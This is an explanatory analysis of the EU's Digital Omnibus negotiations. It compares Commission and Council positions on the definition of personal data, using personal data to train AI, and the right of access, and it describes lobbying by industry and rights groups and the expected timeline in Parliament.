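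*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the package's promised saving as €5 billion by 2029. A June note from the Council of the European Union records the Commission's assurance that the standard of protection for fundamental rights would stay the same. Rights groups reject that assurance, especially for three provisions.

| Provision | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
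|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identified or identifiable person | Information is not personal for a company that can't itself identify the person | Definition unchanged, but a new Article 25a says coded data are not personal for a recipient that can't identify the person |
| Use of personal data to train AI | No specific rule; companies often rely on their "legitimate interest" | Article 88c names legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI | The same legal basis, in Article 88bis |
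| Right of access to one's data | Companies may refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests | Companies may also refuse people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection | Companies may refuse "unfounded or excessive" requests more easily |

### The definition of personal data

The definition of personal data determines whether a company has any duties under the GDPR. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a software company that can't identify the patients. Under the Commission's text, the records would be personal data for the hospital but not for the company, even if the company sold them to a data broker who could work out who the patients were.

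The Commission had some support in case law. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, describes the change as an attempt to codify recent Court of Justice rulings on coded data. But the EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon warned that much of the data behind online advertising would no longer count as personal, which would make it easier for hostile states and scammers to exploit.

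Nine days after the joint opinion, the Council's Cypriot Presidency had a compromise text without the new definition. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and the removal of proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions. Il Sole 24 Ore attributes the retreat to the authorities' opinion. Rights groups had also asked for the definition to be dropped and got what they wanted, but the evidence of influence is stronger for the authorities.

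The gain is also smaller than the unchanged definition suggests, because Article 25a brings back part of the Commission's idea. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), coded data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. The software company would therefore still fall outside the GDPR as long as it kept the records to itself, but it would be processing personal data if it passed them to a broker who could identify the patients. A contractor that handles the records on the hospital's behalf would always be covered.

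Rights groups have therefore kept protection against onward sale, which the Commission's text would have removed. In June, 15 technology, start-up and retail associations also objected to an earlier version of the article, saying it left unclear when the GDPR applies and contradicted the Court's rulings (FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026)).

### Personal data for training AI

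A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must need the data for a lawful purpose, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its interest. Developers already train AI models on this basis, though lawyers dispute how far it extends. The Commission wanted to settle the dispute by writing this use into the GDPR.

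The Council at first opposed Article 88c and rejected it in its second compromise, dated 15 April. Agence Europe presented the decision as final in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The governments were stricter than the data protection authorities, which had accepted the legal basis on condition that lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). Article 88c was still missing from the compromise of 21 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

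Industry then campaigned to bring it back. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* criticised the general direction of the Council's talks. On 24 June the 15 associations asked governments to reconsider the AI clause and not to rush. The ambassadors were due to approve the Council's position two days later, but Germany and seven other governments asked for more time and the item came off the agenda. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement by a Czech industry association, called the delay a "limited but tangible success" for the more than 30 associations behind another joint appeal. Ireland took over the Presidency in July, and by September its draft contained the AI article again.

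Industry clearly got what it asked for. Its influence is harder to establish, because the eight governments that asked for the delay represent about half of the EU's population, enough to block any text. Germany also wanted more than the associations did. It proposed exempting some companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR altogether, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Fewer governments objected to the AI clause. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real people's data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology.

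Privacy campaigners and other readers disagree about what the adopted clause does. Cornelißen thinks it leaves the balancing test in place, because the test is part of the legal basis the clause refers to. Schrems's organisation noyb thinks it makes AI use lawful almost automatically, with the company's interest presumed to outweigh the user's privacy (noyb's *AI* (2026)). Suppose a social network trains a model on posts that users wrote fifteen years ago. On Cornelißen's reading, a user could still argue before a data protection authority that her privacy outweighs the company's interest, whereas on noyb's reading she would be very likely to lose that argument. If the clause survives the trilogue, the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

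noyb has a stronger case on the safeguards. The Council's text refers to the right to object and to the general duty to take protective measures, both of which the GDPR already contains. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training. Under the existing right, the user must give reasons that relate to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. Here the Council's position protects people less than the Commission's did.

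The Council tightened the rules for sensitive data, such as health information. Such data is allowed in training material only incidentally, and a company that finds any must delete it. If it can't, it must keep the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties.

### The right of access

Anyone can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. Companies complain that some people use this right for other purposes, such as collecting evidence for a lawsuit. In response, the Commission proposed treating such use as abuse and lowering the standard of proof companies must meet to refuse a request as excessive.

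Trade unions have a particular reason to object. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), an article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, points out that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The study concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights and make misuse of data at work harder to uncover. A driver who asks why an app cut his pay may be protecting his data, his wages or both, and the Commission's wording would give the company grounds to argue that he is only protecting his wages.

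The Council also wants to make refusals easier. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Council plans to simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, and Cornelißen notes that the Council's announcement leaves open how far this would go. The Council would also relax some duties to inform people in low-risk situations. Together these changes could weaken the safeguards on AI, since people can hardly object to a company training on their data if they don't know the company has it.

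Germany asked for deeper cuts, proposing to limit people's rights to information and correction in their dealings with AI companies, according to noyb's *KI* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but the German vote was not a win for privacy. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany had wanted a prior impact assessment and a shorter interval before websites may ask again for consent to cookies, and thought the package protected trade secrets too weakly.

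### Who would benefit from the changes

The 15 associations argue that without a workable legal basis, AI development on European data may move elsewhere, and smaller European firms will have to train on poorer datasets. They say companies would still have to weigh people's interests and let them opt out. The Irish ministers who announced the Council's position made a similar case, promising lower costs and easier cross-border business while keeping privacy standards high.

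noyb and Berjon reply that the largest American companies would gain most, because they already hold the data and can afford the lawyers. Both sides have a point. A clear rule is worth more to a start-up that can't risk a long court case than to Google, which can. But a start-up has no twenty-year archive of messages to train on, so the same rule would give Google far more material. Berjon also doubts the economic benefit, citing the Commission's own estimate that all its simplification packages together, not just the digital one, would save less than €12 billion a year, roughly 0.07% of the EU's GDP.

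Business has not always asked for major changes to the GDPR. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called it a "fit-for-purpose framework" in February and blamed the cookie rules instead, although it later backed the appeal for more legal certainty on AI. The one proposal that rights groups liked also concerned cookies. The Commission wanted people to set their tracking preferences once, in the browser, and websites to respect them. Germany and France warned that this would harm the European economy, and the 15 associations feared that it would strengthen the few companies that make browsers. The Council deleted the proposal but kept a rule that refusing cookies must take one click. Under the Council's version, a website would have to wait four months before asking again, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

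The Council would also weaken a rule suggested by the rights network EDRi, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. It would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

### noyb's campaign and the November appeal

On 21 September noyb published the leaked Irish draft and Germany's proposals, and called the AI clause a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Irish Times covered the warning in *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), while Ireland was chairing the talks. Two days later the European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) asked governments to reject the clause, arguing in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that it would let large technology companies exploit students' and teachers' data.

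The governments adopted the clause a month later. They had added the reference to the right to object that several of them wanted, but noyb does not regard this as a concession. The campaign may have come too late to do more, because the governments that wanted the clause had already shown in June that they could block any deal without it. Rights groups had celebrated the clause's removal in the spring, when the text was only a draft that the Presidency could change.

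noyb then turned to Parliament. On 12 October it published ratings of more than 1,000 amendments, much as LobbyPlag had done in 2013 (noyb's *Ranking* (2026)). The scores on GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, its website, fit a simple subtraction. The social democrats, for example, have 37 amendments on one side and 25 on the other, which gives +12. The Greens score +17 and the Left +12. The liberal Renew group comes out at zero, although its members hold five of the top ten places for resisting the Commission's changes. The EPP did worst. Like LobbyPlag's ratings, these are campaigners' own judgements.

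The coalition appeal came on 19 November, exactly a year after the Commission's proposal. Its signatories include civil society organisations, consumer associations, trade unions, academics, individuals and some companies, according to *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French Human Rights League (LDH). They say that the "race" for AI data is a pretext for weakening the rules. They also argue that the Commission's changes, promised as simplification, would replace settled concepts with new definitions that add complexity and legal uncertainty. Companies that have spent years adapting to the GDPR can agree with that argument without caring much about privacy. Governments had already fixed their position before the appeal, so Parliament is where it could still change the text.

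### Parliament and the calendar

Parliament has no position yet on any of the three provisions, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, said there are "no compromises" for her on data protection. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the EPP, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft.

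They need a committee majority before the negotiations can begin. If the EPP allies with the groups to its right, they could loosen the rules further than the Council has. If it allies with the social democrats and Renew, they would probably have to give up some of the changes. noyb's ratings suggest that an alliance with the right is less certain than it was on machinery, since the far-right Patriots scored only slightly below zero and the Sovereigns scored zero.

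Kaljurand expects Parliament to finalize its position in February 2027, after the committee vote. Trilogues could start soon afterwards, with Lithuania, which takes over the Council Presidency in January, negotiating for the governments. EU leaders had asked for a deal on all pending omnibus proposals by the end of 2026, but that will not happen. The cookie rules would take longer because they are in a directive, and governments would have 24 months to write the changes into national law.

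The Commission's ongoing Digital Fitness Check, a general "stress test" of EU digital law, could reopen both the GDPR and the AI Act. The June draft of the data omnibus mentions further changes that may follow from it. The public consultation closed on 11 March 2026. Mondaq lists no official timetable for the next steps, only "2027-2028 onwards". The Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's duties are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies. That report could give Germany another chance to propose exempting "low-risk" organisations, an idea that even some of its allies in the Council did not support in 2026.
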